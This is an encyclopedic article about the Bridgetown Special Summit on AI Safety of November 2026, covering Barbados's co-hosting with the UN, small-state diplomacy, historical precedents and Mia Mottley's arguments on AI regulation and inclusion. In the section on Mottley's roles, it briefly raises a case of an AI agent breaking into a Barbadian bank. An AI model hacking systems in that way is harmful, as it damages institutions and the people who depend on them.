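# Barbados, Mia Mottley and small states at the Bridgetown AI safety summit of November 2026

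## The summit of 23 November 2026 and its background

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety was an international meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), held on 23 November 2026 in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. The Barbadian government and the United Nations co-hosted it, and Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, led it. The aim was to narrow the gap between fast-growing AI risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a preview by the UN's own news service carried by Global Issues.

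AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Much of the concern in Bridgetown was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Which models count as frontier changes quickly, and a model that led the field in 2023 is far behind in 2026. Like most countries, Barbados is a customer for these models, and it builds none of its own.

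### Barbados, Mottley and Guterres

Barbados is an eastern Caribbean country of about 430 square kilometres and roughly 280,000 people. Its economy depends mainly on tourism and international financial services and produces about $7 billion a year. The World Bank classes it as a high-income country. Barbados became independent from Britain in 1966 and a republic in November 2021, when a president replaced the British monarch as head of state. The prime minister and cabinet run the government and answer to an elected parliament.

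The UN counts Barbados among the small island developing states (SIDS), a group of about 40 island and low-lying coastal countries that it recognises as sharing particular economic and environmental vulnerabilities, such as dependence on a few exports and exposure to storms and rising seas. Membership does not depend on income, so Barbados is included even though it is a high-income country.

Mottley, a lawyer who leads the Barbados Labour Party, has been prime minister since May 2018 and is the first woman in the post. Guterres was prime minister of Portugal from 1995 to 2002 and later ran the UN refugee agency. He became Secretary-General in January 2017. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), the UN news service's account of the day, notes that he leaves office at the end of December 2026. The summit fell about five weeks before then, so his successor will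 have to pursue most of what he asked for there.

### The programme

On 31 October, a little over three weeks before the summit, the Barbadian outlet Nationnews reported the date in *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026). Some participants attended in person and others online.

In his opening remarks, Guterres said that AI could improve health systems and weather forecasts, but that its risks were growing just as fast and countries differed greatly in their ability to manage them. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also accepted that national approaches could differ, provided that countries used comparable evaluations and common terminology and learned from one another's serious incidents.

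Guterres and Mottley then held a public conversation, in which he argued that power had once shifted between countries but was now passing from states to a few companies and individuals. He said the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were poorly equipped for this change. The programme also included roundtables, and UN News announced that the second would focus on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity because developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits.

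Two prominent speakers appeared only in video messages. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement of principles that he wants to make a condition of market access. Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, conceded that in some ways AI was "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also wanted AI to spread faster, especially in the global South. Both points were relevant to the many delegates from countries that have too little AI and too little protection from it.

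Guterres and Mottley closed the day with a joint press conference. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a page that fact-checks claims from the event, lists it at 12:15 p.m. Eastern time, or 1:15 p.m. in Barbados. If that is right, the summit lasted little more than a morning.

UN News said beforehand that the discussions would not cover military uses of AI. A likely reason is that the UN's new forum on AI deals only with civilian systems, while states already discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere. On the day, Guterres nevertheless repeated his support for a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets. On 24 November he raised military uses at the Security Council, where, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he warned against connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons.

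The organisers expected calls to action and pledges, and planned no negotiated outcome. Diplomats bargain over the wording of a negotiated text until every government at the table can accept it, which takes long preparation and lets a reluctant state strike out what it dislikes. Calls to action and pledges can be quicker and bolder, but they commit only the governments that choose to make them. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. At the press conference, Guterres asked UN member states to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

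### Who took part

Three days before the summit, UN News reported that about 150 participants were expected. They were to include ministers from Norway and Finland, leaders of AI companies, heads of AI safety institutes (mostly government bodies that test advanced models) and members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts.

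Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), a Chinese-language report from China's state news agency, put attendance at more than 250 representatives of governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, well above the 150 the UN had given beforehand. Neither the UN nor Xinhua said whether its figure included people who joined online. The UN may have counted only places in the hall while Xinhua counted everyone connected, or the gap may be due to late registrations. Nothing published so far shows which explanation is correct.

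Attendance is easier to confirm by category than by name. Xinhua's report confirms that companies and safety institutes took part, as the UN had predicted. The advance list is the only evidence that the Norwegian minister, the American diplomat, the Chinese experts and the members of the scientific panel attended. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* relays a statement in which the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne commented on the summit's results, which suggests but does not prove that Ranne took part.

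The background to the Nordic ministers' presence on the list was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued by the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, presented Bridgetown as a way to use the momentum of that call and of a similar one, the Paris Call, from a summit that Macron had hosted. Gill said 17 states and 10 AI developers supported the Paris Call, while Macron, speaking on the day of the Bridgetown summit, claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Gill also said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017.

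The companies were more divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. It also reported that in September President Donald Trump had gathered top executives to sign an agreement built mainly on self-regulation. The summit was thus calling for independent oversight, which the government of the leading AI country had not chosen.

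### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The proposals made at the summit rely on two new UN bodies. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that one gives every country a voice in governing AI and the other gives all countries the same evidence to work from.

In 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts Guterres had convened, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report found that 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of the significant recent international initiatives on AI governance, while only seven countries, all of them developed, belonged to every one. It recommended a scientific panel and a global forum. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through a resolution that all member states endorsed, according to UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*.

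The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from different regions and disciplines. They serve in their personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, as Guterres stressed in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. They assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and report on it every year. The Panel has no power to make rules or to enter companies and inspect their models. UN India reported that its members were in place by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In a preliminary report presented on 6 July, they warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with what AI systems can do. On 22 November, the day before the Bridgetown meeting, the Panel released a shorter brief on how countries can build their own AI capacity, and Guterres drew on it in his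 opening remarks.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member state, and companies, academics and civil society also take part. It is meant to help them exchange good practice, make different national rules work together and share information about significant AI incidents. The Panel presents its annual report there. The Dialogue can bring governments closer to a common position, but it does not make laws for them. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) covered the first session, which ran for two days in Geneva from 6 July 2026. The next will be in New York in 2027.

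In Bridgetown, Guterres said that 111 of the countries that came to Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, and he cited this as proof that the forum fills a need. He presumably meant international meetings devoted to AI, since every member state had a part in the resolution of 2025. On that reading, his figure fits well with the 118 countries that the advisory body had found outside all the main initiatives two years earlier. Attendance is a modest gain, though, because a country can sit through two days in Geneva and still have no one at home who can test a model.

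### Earlier AI summits

Governments had been holding summits on AI for three years before Bridgetown. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. It produced the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement to work together on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries signed it, including the United States and China, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety Summit 2024*. South Korea and Britain jointly ran the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, with much of it held online. The next two were in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* describes the New Delhi meeting as the first of these summits in the global South.

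*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the early meetings with three achievements: the Bletchley Declaration, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made by AI companies, and an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The report grew out of Bletchley and is separate from the work of the UN's Scientific Panel, which was created later. The paper attributes these results partly to the series' format and regular schedule. A small group of governments with advanced AI industries, or close ties to them, could move quickly, and the companies came because those governments mattered to them.

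The same arrangement left most countries out. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Summits*, by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, defines the summits as meetings hosted by states, and a host state largely decides whom to invite and what to discuss. Guterres was one of the hosts in Bridgetown, whereas the UN had been a guest in Paris, where he began his *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit* by thanking Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, for organising the event. With the UN as co-host, a meeting on a small island could reach all 193 member states. Its ideas could also be taken up afterwards at the Global Dialogue, which will meet again whichever government holds the next summit.

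The meeting was held in the UN's name but did not have the UN's formal powers. A Secretary-General can invite governments and urge them to act, but only member states can adopt a resolution or a treaty, and they adopted neither in Bridgetown. Attendance was also not universal. Even the higher count of 250 is little more than one person for each UN member, and it includes people from companies, universities and campaign groups.

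## Why a small island state co-hosted

### Small states and how they gain influence

A small state has a small population, economy and diplomatic service compared with the states and companies it deals with. International bodies use different population limits to define one. The Commonwealth and the World Bank generally use 1.5 million. The Forum of Small States, a group that Singapore started at the UN in 1992, admits countries of up to about 10 million people and has more than 100 members. Barbados is small by either measure, and some of the companies that sell it AI are worth many times what its economy produces in a year.

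Political scientists have argued for decades about how poorly a state's size predicts its influence. In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), Robert Keohane sorted states by the effect their leaders could expect to have on the international system. The lowest group could do little except in groups so large that no single member had much influence. Tom Long was more hopeful in *Small States, Great Power?* (2017), arguing that a small state can use assets of its own, such as its location or reputation, borrow power from a stronger partner, or act through groups and institutions. Long had great powers in mind as the stronger partner. In Bridgetown the partner was the UN, which has no army or market to lend but can get invitees to respond.

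Two of the four methods that recur in this literature are convening and building coalitions. In convening, a government offers a venue and a chair, and rivals accept because the host is too weak to exploit the meeting. Finland offered in 1969 to host a conference on European security, and in 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act there. Coalitions help small states most in the UN General Assembly, where Barbados and China each have one vote. Barbados belongs to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional organisation whose 14 UN members can vote as a bloc when they agree.

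A third method is to develop expertise on a single issue, partly out of necessity. Diana Panke, in *Dwarfs in International Negotiations* (2012), pointed out that a small foreign ministry cannot follow every negotiation, so it does better to choose a few and prepare for them thoroughly. The last method is moral standing as an affected party. Jack Corbett, Xu Yi-chong and Patrick Weller (2019) studied small states in international organisations and concluded that they gained from presenting their vulnerability skilfully. Diplomats had to turn that vulnerability into a claim that others would recognise.

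A state that uses these methods to change what other countries consider acceptable behaviour is a norm entrepreneur. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the standard account in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Norm entrepreneurs first persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. If enough governments adopt it, the standard reaches a tipping point and others join quickly, partly to protect their reputations, until it becomes routine. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this seldom happened before about a third of all states had adopted the standard, and that the support of certain "critical" states mattered more than the total number. Christine Ingebritsen (2002) used the idea to explain how the Scandinavian countries, despite having little military power, had strengthened international standards on the environment, aid and conflict resolution.

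By that rule of thumb, a norm on controlling frontier AI would need the support of about 64 of the UN's 193 members. When the Bridgetown summit opened, 32 states, half that number, backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. The critical states for AI are the ones where the leading developers work, and a small state cannot make up for their absence, however many others it recruits.

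### How the summit came about

Neither the UN nor the Barbadian government appears to have said publicly who proposed the summit, and both presented it as a joint event. A Nationnews headline about the plan on 31 October named Barbados as the host, while Robert Chase's Barbados Today column, *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), called the summit "UN-led", but press wording is weak evidence of who proposed it.

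According to Global Issues, the summit was to open discussion on Secretary-General Guterres's proposal for a multilateral framework on AI risk. His proposal was the main item of business, which suggests that the UN wanted an occasion to launch it. Guterres's office may have approached Mottley about co-hosting, or she may have offered. They had an opportunity to talk in late September, when Mottley was in New York during the week of the General Assembly's high-level debate.

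Barbadians read about the Bridgetown summit 23 days before it began, whereas India's prime minister had offered to host the New Delhi summit a year in advance. The short notice would fit a decision taken in September or October, although governments often make such decisions privately long before they announce them.

Officials said more about why the summit should happen than about why Barbados should co-host it. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited the gap in capacity that the summit was meant to narrow and the momentum from September's General Assembly. Both reasons would also have applied to a meeting in Nairobi or Geneva. Five explanations could account for the choice of Barbados and its willingness to take part.

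### Exposure to a technology made elsewhere

Barbados uses AI systems it had no part in designing. A fault or an attack can therefore affect a Barbadian bank or hospital even though every decision about the model is made in another country. Both hosts gave this reason. According to EconoTimes, Guterres said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. Mottley complained that small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them, according to a report carried by allAfrica (2026). She also argued, Xinhua reported, that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems.

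This explanation fits nearly every country. Jamaica, Fiji and Ghana buy the same models on much the same terms. Exposure gives Barbados a motive and the moral standing of an affected party, but it cannot explain why Barbados hosted the summit rather than one of them.

The case would be stronger if Barbados had a long record of diplomacy on AI, and a British government summary from the weeks before the summit does not support it. On 2 November, two days after the news of the summit broke, Mottley met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose country had begun the series of AI summits in 2023. *PM meeting with Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists climate change, reform of international debt rules and a dialogue on the legacy of the transatlantic slave trade, but not AI. Governments write such summaries to suit themselves, and the two leaders may well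 have discussed the summit anyway. Still, it would be surprising for her hosts to leave out AI if it had been at the top of Mottley's agenda.

### A host outside the US-China contest

The United States and China lead in AI and compete over it, so a summit in either country would look to the other like an attempt to take charge of the rules. The rivalry had already shown at that year's meetings. In July the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, titled its background guide for an AI dialogue *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Barbados has no frontier developer to protect, and it has reasons to stay on good terms with both countries. It joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2019, and the United States is one of its largest sources of tourists.

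Neither co-host is known to have given this as a reason, so it remains an inference. The guest list offers some support, since the UN expected both a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. A theme in Guterres's speeches also supports it. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he congratulated India on organising the first AI summit in the global South and said that "a handful of countries" could not decide AI's future. A host from the global South suited that message better than another European capital would have.

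However, Guterres has not avoided the rivals. In July 2026 he spoke at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. Speaking at someone else's conference commits the UN to less than co-hosting does, so the visit weakens the neutrality explanation but does not refute it. A bigger difficulty is that the UN already has neutral premises in Geneva, where the Global Dialogue took place the same month. If the only aim had been to stay neutral, Geneva would have been cheaper. Neutrality may have ruled out some hosts, but it would have left dozens of countries to choose from.

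### Barbados's record and its ties with Guterres

Barbados has long worked with the UN on problems far larger than itself. It joined in December 1966, days after independence. In 1994 it hosted the first UN conference on the sustainable development of small island states, whose action plan is named after the country, and in 2021 it hosted a session of the UN's trade and development conference, held mostly online. The UN also runs its work in the eastern Caribbean from an office in Barbados. Officials who needed a summit at short notice would have known whom to call and what the island could handle.

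Guterres and Mottley also met at least twice in 2025. In February, Guterres was in Bridgetown for a meeting of CARICOM's heads of government. According to the United Nations' *Readout of the Secretary-General’s meeting with H.E. Ms. Mia Amor Mottley* (2025), he thanked Barbados for its active role as CARICOM's chair and commended it for leading efforts to reform international finance through the Bridgetown Initiative, Mottley's best-known campaign. They also discussed Haiti, climate change and antimicrobial resistance, the process by which germs stop responding to drugs. They met again in Belém, Brazil, on 6 November and, according to the United Nations, discussed climate action and security in the Caribbean.

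Guterres's praise for Barbadian diplomacy is on record. It is a plausible inference that this praise led to the choice of host, because he had seen Mottley take up a technical subject, give it a name and keep other governments talking about it. The inference is weakened by the absence of AI from the listed topics of both meetings, the second of which took place barely a year before the summit. Evidence that the UN first asked two or three other governments, and that they declined, would make personal ties look much less important. A letter or message from Guterres to Mottley suggesting that Barbados co-host would make them look more important.

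### Timing and convenience

Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, notes that Guterres had become increasingly vocal about AI as his term neared its end. Member states had not yet chosen his successor, but he said he would advise that person that humanity had to control AI properly to keep control of its world. The Global Dialogue had met in July and would not meet again until 2027, after he had left office. If he wanted to present a framework to governments at a meeting on AI while he was still in the post, he had to arrange one, and late November was close to his last chance.

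Gill gave part of this explanation when he spoke of momentum. The part about the end of Guterres's term is an inference from dates, but the dates are close enough to make the inference strong. Evidence that the two hosts had set the date before September would disprove Gill's part but not the part about Guterres.

The summit may also have been held in Barbados for convenience, if the UN's Scientific Panel had already arranged to meet there that week. Many of the right experts would then have been on the island, and the organisers could have built a summit around them. The UN expected Panel members at the summit, and the Panel published its brief on AI capacity the day before. These facts are equally consistent with the summit having been arranged first and the Panel having planned around it. Knowing which was booked first would settle the question, but neither organiser has published this.

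### Standing, investment and partnerships

Hosting also brings rewards. Benjamin de Carvalho and Iver Neumann argued in *Small State Status Seeking* (2015), a book about Norway, that small states seek recognition by making themselves useful to the international system, and that this recognition is worth having even without immediate gain. A day with AI executives and the heads of safety institutes could bring gains too, such as a testing programme, a training scheme or a company looking for a Caribbean office. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, called for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, which includes Barbados.

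The explanation that Barbados co-hosted the summit to raise its profile is almost certainly an inference, because governments do not state that motive. There is little direct evidence for it. Three days after the summit, Nationnews' *Hill named to global AI Advisory Board* (2026) reported that Mark Hill, the chief executive of the state agency Export Barbados, had joined a new independent advisory board on AI. The appointment has no known connection to the summit, and organisations usually choose board members more than three days in advance.

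Mottley is unlikely to have hosted the summit in order to become UN Secretary-General, since she had just passed up the chance to run. Observers had discussed her as a possible candidate, but in September she explained to an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York why she had not entered the race. Jamaica Observer's *Mottley says national, regional responsibilities behind decision* (2026) reports that her duties to Barbados and the wider Caribbean were among the main reasons. She could still have wanted standing for her country, and that explanation would be much stronger if a participant traced an investment or partnership back to the meeting.

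On the present evidence, timing and Mottley's relationship with Guterres best explain why Barbados co-hosted. Many countries share its exposure and neutrality, and the rewards of hosting would have tempted all of them. Guterres needed a host within a few weeks or months, and Mottley was a head of government he knew well, in a country where the UN already had staff. This explanation also fits the short notice and the absence of AI from their earlier meetings. It would need revising if Barbados showed that it had made the first approach.

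### Three small states that changed the world's agenda

Small states have raised global issues before, and three cases suggest what Barbados could hope for. Malta had been independent for three years when its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, warned a committee of the UN General Assembly on 1 November 1967 that technically advanced countries would soon be able to mine and militarise the ocean floor. He proposed that the seabed beyond national limits should be the "common heritage of mankind". The Assembly set up a seabed committee within weeks and adopted the principle in 1970. Negotiations on a full law of the sea ran from 1973 to 1982, and the resulting convention came into force in November 1994, 27 years after Pardo's speech.

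Pardo got an international authority to regulate seabed mining, based in Jamaica. But coastal states also claimed economic zones 200 nautical miles wide, which took many of the most valuable resources out of the common heritage and bitterly disappointed him. Industrial countries then had the mining rules rewritten in 1994 before most of them would join, and the United States still stayed out. The closest parallel to AI is Pardo's reasoning, since he wanted rules for a technology before a few countries had taken all the benefit. But in 1967 nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially and no state owned it, whereas companies own frontier models, develop them inside national borders and already sell them around the world. Mottley said in Bridgetown that the horse had bolted.

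Drug traffickers had more money and guns than Caribbean courts and police could cope with, so in August 1989 the government of Trinidad and Tobago, led by A. N. R. Robinson, asked the UN General Assembly to consider an international criminal court that could try them. The Assembly passed the question to the International Law Commission, its body of legal experts, which had worked on the idea in the early 1950s until the Cold War stopped it. The commission finished a draft in 1994. By then the wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda had led the Security Council to create special tribunals, and a permanent court looked far more realistic. In Rome in July 1998, 120 states voted for the court's statute, with seven against and 21 abstaining. The court opened in July 2002 with power over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but the negotiators had left out drug trafficking.

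Trinidad and Tobago got the court, but not for the purpose it had wanted. Its position was still similar to that of Barbados, because in both cases private actors based abroad could do damage that a small country's institutions could not prevent or punish. But every government wanted fewer drug traffickers, while Barbados wants more AI, on better terms, from the same firms it would like to restrain. The court's supporters could also draw on the Nuremberg trials and decades of drafting, whereas AI has no comparable body of law.

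Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people, moved fastest. Law students from the region started a campaign in 2019 to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. Vanuatu's government announced in September 2021 that it would take up the campaign, and it assembled a core group of 18 countries. In March 2023 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to ask the court what international law requires of states on climate change. In July 2025, just under four years after the government's announcement, the judges answered unanimously that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and that a state that breaches them may owe reparations.

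An advisory opinion does not bind anyone, though lawyers can cite it in cases that end in binding rulings. Vanuatu could ask its question because climate treaties already existed for the court to interpret, and because scientists had spent more than three decades producing assessments that governments approved line by line. The UN's panel on AI had worked for less than a year when the Bridgetown summit met. There is also no worldwide treaty on AI safety, so a court would struggle to say what duty a state had broken when a model trained in one country did harm in another.

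All three countries used the General Assembly, where a large majority can start a process without the consent of the great powers. Each asked for something specific: a committee, a draft statute, or an answer to a legal question. The great powers later weakened the results or stayed outside them. Guterres wants governments to develop his framework within a year, about a quarter of the time the quickest of these efforts took. The framework is less demanding than a treaty, which should help, but he and Mottley left Bridgetown without an Assembly resolution.

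### What a host controls

A sceptic would say that Mottley and Barbados only provided the venue, while others decided the substance. The summit's central proposal was Guterres's. According to Telecompaper, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said afterwards that the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call on frontier models, so those two governments could also claim some credit for the outcome. The companies that build the models left as free to act as they had been before.

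The usual reply is that a host influences who attends and what they discuss. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argued that power includes keeping a subject from reaching a vote as well as winning one. Jonas Tallberg's *The Power of the Chair* (2010) found that those who preside over international negotiations can shape results because they control the agenda and know what each party will accept. The AI summits support this view. Britain invited China to Bletchley Park in 2023 over the objections of some British politicians, and China signed the declaration. The subject also changed with each host. France dropped "safety" from the title and held an "Action" summit, and India's was about "Impact".

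The Bridgetown summit again focused on safety, but it included a roundtable on access and inclusion and a public conversation that used a hacked bank in Barbados as its example. Xinhua reported that Mottley relayed participants' appeal for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The same report mentions a proposal for shared regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. The person who sums up a meeting has some choice over which requests the outside world hears about, especially when there is no negotiated text to check the summary against.

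It is harder to establish how much of this was Barbados's doing, because the UN was also a host and Guterres had been making similar arguments about inequality for years. An early draft of the programme, or a list of people whom only one of the hosts wanted to invite, would show whose choices prevailed. Even full control of the agenda would not have guaranteed other governments' support. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French government chose the guests, the subject and the text, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

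## What Mia Mottley did and argued

### Her four roles at the summit

Mottley spoke in Bridgetown as head of the host government, as a representative of small and climate-vulnerable states, and for herself. She also reported what participants had asked for. These roles overlapped, so it is easy to credit her with other people's proposals.

Mottley co-hosted the meeting as head of government and took questions beside Guterres at the end. Verum Signal published timestamped quotations from that press conference. When a reporter asked how Barbados was keeping up with AI, she replied that CARICOM's leaders had agreed to set up an AI commission. She added that Barbados had spent three to four years digitising its records, including those of the transatlantic slave trade.

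Mottley gave her own views mainly in the public conversation with Guterres. A questioner raised the case of an AI agent breaking into a Barbadian bank, and asked whether its developer should have to pay and whether the government needed an emergency cut-off. She said yes to both, allAfrica reported. She added that a cut-off had to be a condition of the sale. She also argued that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

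Mottley spoke for other countries in complaining that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. At the press conference, a reporter asked whether small states needed enforceable rules on AI and whether Barbados would lead the effort. In the answers that followed, Mottley brought up the 77 members of the Climate Vulnerable Forum, which Barbados chairs.

In her fourth role, she told reporters that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. That request closely resembles the earlier Finnish and Norwegian call, so it probably did not start with her. Xinhua also attributed two other requests to participants rather than to Mottley: stronger institutions to manage AI risks and shared regional pools of AI chips.

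The two largest proposals of the day came from Guterres. He had put forward the risk framework before the summit and had proposed the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to the General Assembly. He presented the call for talks on the framework as a joint one, saying "we" were issuing it from Bridgetown, so Mottley lent it her support as co-host.

### Her central argument

Mottley's main argument survives in paraphrase, in two reports by Xinhua, one in Chinese and one in English. It has two premises and a conclusion:

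1. Safety and inclusion cannot be separated, either in using AI or in regulating it.
2. A country that cannot understand and regulate an AI system cannot protect its people.
3. Every country should therefore have the opportunity to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a counterexample to the claim that safety and inclusion go together. It was meant to make the world safer by letting only five states keep nuclear weapons. AI models that can find security flaws are useful to criminals as well as to banks, so wider access could create more attackers. On this view, a poor country might be safer if fewer people everywhere had access to the most capable models.

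No report records Mottley answering this objection, but her remark that the horse had already bolted suggests she might reply that attackers abroad already have capable models, and that Barbados would gain nothing by going without the tools to defend itself. The nuclear treaty also supports her more than it first appears to, because countries that gave up the bomb were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and belong to the agency that carries out inspections. Her premise is therefore convincing if inclusion means a share in defence and oversight, but much weaker if it means giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities.

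The claim about protection also has exceptions, because small countries protect their people from many things they cannot test themselves. Barbados does not crash-test cars or certify airliner designs. A Caribbean regulatory office recommends medicines to governments in the region, based largely on approvals by bigger regulators elsewhere. A government could do the same with AI by accepting only systems that a trusted foreign authority had approved.

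Mottley gave a partial answer in September 2024, while discussing the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at a Council on Foreign Relations event in New York. According to the event transcript, *Blueprints for a Greener Tomorrow*, she said that outsiders often make decisions affecting small islands without knowing the consequences. She added that most small states have no "buffer for error", meaning that a mistake a large economy would absorb can overwhelm them.

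A better answer is that AI has few regulators whose decisions a small state could rely on. An American or European medicines agency can keep an unsafe drug off the market, but the safety code that American technology executives accepted at President Trump's September meeting is voluntary, as Grenada Chronicle noted. The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it does not require a regulator's approval before they sell. If a large market introduced such approvals, Barbados could rely on them for much of what it needs, and Mottley's second premise would be much weaker.

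Her conclusion also goes further than her premises support. To understand and regulate an AI system, a government must be able to test it, or have someone it trusts do so, but it does not have to build one. Barbados also could not afford frontier development, since the leading developers each spend more in a year than its whole economy produces. In Mottley's defense, she asked for an opportunity to build AI and did not say that every country should have a frontier laboratory. A Barbadian team could adapt an open model, which anyone may download and modify, for local hospitals or courts.

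The phrase "on its own terms" is harder to defend. A seller may reject terms set by a country with such a small market. A government could also use AI on its own terms to watch journalists or censor opponents. If many more countries built powerful systems, the human control that participants asked for would be harder to check. Mottley has not publicly explained how she would reconcile each country's freedom with common limits, although her earlier speeches leave little doubt that she wants AI to serve democracy.

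### What she said about AI before the summit

In September 2023, Mottley told a meeting in Cuba of the G77, a large group of developing countries, that science and technology should not run amok. According to Barbados Today, she asked for accountability and transparency so that democracy would not unravel. A week later, in her *Address to the 78th United Nations General Assembly* (Mottley, 2023), she said that generative AI needed a framework for regulation and backed Guterres's efforts to create one. She worried mainly about false news, because a democracy cannot function if its citizens do not share the same facts. She also admitted that few people were focusing on AI, since climate disasters were taking up all the attention.

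A year later she connected AI with inequality. In *Prime Minister of Barbados Addresses the Summit of the Future* (Barbados Prime Minister's Office, 2024), a transcript of her speech to a UN meeting on reforming global institutions, she said that Africa's lack of digital technology and even basic electricity would condemn people to live in "two separate worlds", and that unregulated AI might threaten human civilisation itself. She raised both dangers in one sentence without explaining how one leads to the other. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, she had linked them by arguing that people without the means to understand AI also lack the means to protect themselves from it.

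Three days after that speech, at the Council on Foreign Relations, she listed the digital divide and unregulated AI, along with pandemics and failing soils, among the problems that the world should jointly pay to solve. She argued that companies that had contributed to a problem, including big technology firms, should help pay to solve it. She later applied much the same principle to a single incident when she agreed that an AI company should pay for a hacked bank.

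In May 2025 she spoke about AI at home, at a rally for her party's winning candidate in a by-election. NationNews' *PM: Need for regional AI policy* reported that she wanted CARICOM to take a single approach to AI and again said the technology could undermine democracy.

AI was less prominent in accounts of her General Assembly speech that September. The United Nations' *Barbados Prime Minister calls for defence of rules-based world order* (2025) led with her argument that small states cannot survive under "the law of the jungle". The causes of disorder it highlighted were war, inequality and the climate crisis, though her argument applies as easily to AI companies as to armies. Gill did not name the 135 leaders who raised AI at the Assembly in 2026, so his count does not show whether Mottley was among them.

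Mottley's belief that governments must regulate AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but the danger she described shifted from false news to exclusion, and then to the weak position of buyers against sellers. Her demands also became more practical. In 2023 she supported a framework in general terms, and in Bridgetown she said what a sales contract should contain.

### The slave code of 1661

At the closing press conference, a reporter asked how optimistic the two hosts were and what the next step should be. In her reply, Mottley said Barbados's slave code of 1661 was the first law in the world to turn human beings into commodities and treat them as chattel (movable property).

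Verum Signal rated the claim overstated, noting that the code was the first comprehensive law of its kind in the English empire but not in the world. Babylonian law treated enslaved people as property more than three thousand years earlier, and Roman law did so in great detail. The Barbadian code was still a landmark. Jamaica adopted a version of it in 1664, and South Carolina's colonists drew on it in the 1690s.

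Her point was probably that people can overturn an unjust system even when it looks permanent. That would suit a question about optimism, and she had used slavery this way before. In September 2024 she cited abolition and the end of apartheid as victories that had once seemed out of reach (Mottley, 2024, *Prime Minister Addresses General Debate, 79th Session*). She may instead have meant the code as a warning about what happens when the law puts commerce before people. The accurate history supports either lesson just as well, and it also shows that other places can copy a small island's laws, whether good or bad.

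### The Bridgetown Initiative

Mottley was already well known abroad for her campaign to change how international lenders treat poor and vulnerable countries. In July 2022 she invited economists, officials and campaigners to Barbados, and the resulting plan became the Bridgetown Initiative. It began from the problem that a country hit by a hurricane has to borrow to rebuild, often at high interest, and then has less to spend on protection against the next one.

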